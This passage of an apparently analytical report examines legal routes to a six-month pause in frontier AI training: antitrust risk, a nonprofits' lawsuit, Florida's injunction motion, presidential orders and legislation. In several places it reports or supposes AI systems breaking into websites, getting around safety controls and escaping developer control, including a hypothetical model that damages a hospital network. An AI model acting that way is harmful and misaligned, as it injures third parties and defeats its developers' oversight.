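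The subscribers have to prove that an agreement exists. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. But losing would be expensive for the companies, because antitrust law triples the damages. If 30 million subscribers each paid $120 over six months and a jury found that the slowdown had cut the value of their subscriptions by 10 per cent, the companies would owe $360 million, or $1.08 billion after tripling.

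Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Several kinds of protection are possible.

| Protection | What it offers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department, or advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agency says whether it would oppose a plan | Subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue |
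| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and damages without tripling, for joint research and standards that companies report to the government | It excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The government must approve it, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive plan would work |
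| Exemption passed by Congress | Protection for whatever conduct the law describes | Congress has to pass it, and it would not bind European regulators |

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought a letter or an advisory opinion would be useful. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

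Officials have been just as suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. The administration later called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

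The suspicion is reasonable, since a halt would let today's leading developers keep selling their models without being overtaken. An antitrust exemption could reduce that danger if it covered only the halt, banned any discussion of prices, required an official at every meeting and expired after 182 days.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of sharing test results, but it doesn't help much with a pause. The existing law that best fits a pause is the Defense Production Act. Its section on voluntary agreements covers direct threats to national defence and will not expire with most of the Act on 11 December. In 2020, officials completed such an agreement on pandemic medical supplies about three months after a first public meeting. An agreement to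 pause would still need approval from an administration that has dismissed the idea.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

A court-ordered pause is not an agreement between the companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to order a pause. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) names them as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

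The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge stop unlawful or unfair business practices. It objects to five practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

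It also claims that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the whole community, such as pollution.

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because laws against breaking into computers already exist. No statute forbids building AGI, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that building it is unfair or a nuisance. The choice of claim also affects what they could win, because judges normally fit an injunction to the violation. If a company's test models broke into a website, a judge would most naturally order the company to isolate them better. OpenAI could answer that it has already done this.

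#### Standing

Plaintiffs need standing, the right to bring a particular claim. In federal court, this requires a concrete injury, which is hard to show when the feared harm would fall on everyone. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (Midpage, 2025), for example, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. He alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case partly for lack of jurisdiction.

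The nonprofits avoided the federal rule by filing in state court, but California has its own rule. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. A nonprofit that had spent months helping schools deal with chatbots might therefore qualify for a claim about chatbots. Showing a loss from a training run that has not yet produced a model would be harder. For the nuisance claim, each plaintiff also needs a special injury that the general public does not share.

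#### Proof of imminent harm

The complaint quotes the companies' own executives, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A court can treat an executive's words as evidence, but this estimate covers the whole future of AI. Spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 1.4 per cent every six months. That does not make a catastrophe likely before trial, though many people would think the risk far too high to accept.

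Judges can act before any harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a toxic waste site and dig up the waste because experts had testified that the chemicals would probably cause serious injury. The experts based their testimony on the soil, an old mine under the site and how the chemicals would react. The nonprofits suing the AI companies need similarly specific evidence about a model or a training method. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, concludes that the evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls is credible but that the claims about existential threats are speculative.

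#### The test for an injunction

A trial could be more than a year away, so a six-month halt would be most useful as a preliminary injunction. Federal judges grant one only if irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of harm was not enough, and lifted restrictions on navy sonar exercises that might injure whales. California judges are more flexible. They consider both the plaintiffs' chance of winning and which side would suffer more in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The risk of an irreversible disaster would count heavily in comparing the harms, but the nonprofits would still need a reasonable legal claim.

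In California, private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction must usually post security to cover the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a halt might cost the developers $1 billion, few nonprofits could provide the security.

State attorneys general have an easier path. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices and a public nuisance. On 28 September the state asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

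Florida need not show that it lost money. Its courts often presume irreparable harm when the state enforces a statute, and they can waive the security requirement. But the state's original complaint mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, so a ban on developing new models may go further than the claims support. OpenAI had also paused its most advanced training eight days before Florida filed the motion, which made it harder to argue immediate danger. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

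A company can also agree to a halt in a settlement. If OpenAI settled with Florida by promising not to restart certain training without an outside review, a judge could make the promise enforceable, and the state would not have to prove that harm was imminent.

### Orders from the president and Congress

The president could announce a halt within a day, but a general order would probably fail in court because existing export and emergency powers do not cover domestic training by American staff. Only a narrow order restricting foreign employees' access to model weights would have a good legal basis.

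Congress could enact the halt under its power over interstate commerce, subject to the constitutional limits already described. The pending shutdown bills would need changes, because they provide for orders about particular models or incidents rather than a general halt. A new bill should avoid naming companies, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people or companies without a trial.

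### The routes compared

| Route | Speed | Legal strength | Open-weight and foreign developers | Evidence needed | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | Hours or days | Very strong | Covers only that company | Whatever persuades its leaders | Rivals continue and the company restarts |
| Rivals agree to pause | Weeks without protection; months with approval | Weak without an exemption or approved agreement | Covers only those that join | Enough to persuade every company, and any official who must approve | An antitrust suit, or one company leaving |
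| A court orders it | Weeks for a preliminary order; a year or more for a final one | Weak for a general halt; better for limits on unsafe testing | Covers only the defendants; cannot recall public weights | Specific proof of likely harm | Standing, proof of harm or the required security |
| The president orders it | Hours or days | Weak for a general halt; better for foreign access to weights | Can cover training in the United States, if lawful; limited reach abroad | A written record that matches the power used | A preliminary injunction |
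| Congress enacts it | Weeks in a crisis; otherwise months or years | Strong if well drafted | Covers all training in the country and American companies abroad | Enough to persuade both chambers, and a record for later court cases | No vote before Congress ends |

Only a statute is likely to make every American developer pause training for the full six months. A supporter who wants something to happen this week would do better to ask each company to pause on its own, because a voluntary pause involves no order that a judge could suspend.

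### A fast order followed by a statute

Officials might use a presidential order to pause frontier AI development while Congress works on a bill. In this hypothetical scenario, a model has just escaped and damaged a hospital network, and the president orders every developer above the threshold to stop training.

| Day | If the order holds | If a court suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The president signs, and all developers stop | The same |
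| 5 | Senators introduce a short bill with the same definitions | The same |
| 10 | One developer sues and asks for a preliminary injunction | The same |
| 30 | The judge refuses, and the halt continues | The judge blocks the order for that developer, which restarts |
| 37 | All developers are still waiting | Its rivals win similar injunctions and restart |
| 75 | The president signs the bill, which continues the halt without a break | The president signs the bill, and everyone stops again |
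| 182 | The halt ends | The halt ends, but one developer has had 45 days of training and the others 38 |

A 45-day gap before the statute takes effect is long enough to defeat the purpose of the pause. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, a developer with 100,000 H100s could perform 8.6 x 10^24 operations a day. It could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days and perform almost four times that many over the whole gap. Real projects lose time to failed runs and experiments, but a company that expected the gap would have its next run ready to start.

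The bill can leave developers little reason to rush training during the gap by forbidding them to use or release, until day 182, any model they trained above the threshold after day 0. It could also ratify the president's order, as Congress has sometimes done for executive actions that lacked a clear legal basis. But Congress could not retroactively criminalize training done while the injunction allowed it.

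The plan needs both the order and the bill to succeed. If the order has an even chance of lasting 75 days and the bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing by then, the chance of an unbroken halt is 15 per cent, assuming the two are independent. A frightening incident would probably raise both chances, since judges and legislators would be responding to the same news. If the order rests on a vague warning, a court could block it and the legislature could reject the bill.

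The president's lawyers also need a serious argument that the order is lawful. Officials should not sign an order they believe is illegal just to get a pause that lasts until a court rules, and a judge who saw evidence that they had done so would have less reason to trust their account of the emergency. If the only serious argument is for restricting foreign employees' access to model weights, the order should cover only that, and officials should ask developers to pause other frontier development voluntarily.

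### Facts that would change the assessment

Developers' training schedules matter most, and outsiders do not know them. If no company planned to start a large run for four months, Congress would have time to act and the weak order would be unnecessary. If three companies were a week from finishing their runs, even a quickly passed statute would come too late to stop them, and limits on using or releasing the new models would be more useful than a halt to training.

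More evidence about past incidents could strengthen or weaken the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those documents showed that engineers had warned of a break-in and managers had continued anyway, a judge might find further harm likely. The case for an injunction would be much weaker if they showed that the new sandboxes had stopped every later attempt. An early ruling in San Francisco that the nonprofits have standing would also make the court route more promising, even if the court then denied an injunction.

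It is still unclear what the antitrust agencies would accept if the companies agreed to pause. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not stop subscribers from suing, but it would make the companies' lawyers less cautious. If the final defence bill contained an antitrust exemption, its wording would determine whether the companies could agree to halt development or only discuss safety.

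The size of the American lead over China affects how long the halt should last. If the lead is about six months, as supporters of the superintelligence treaty estimate, a six-month halt could use up nearly all of it. Nobody has published a list of the safety work that developers would finish in 182 days. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. If the other developers could make changes comparable to OpenAI's in six weeks, a six-week halt would be easier to defend in court and to get through Congress.
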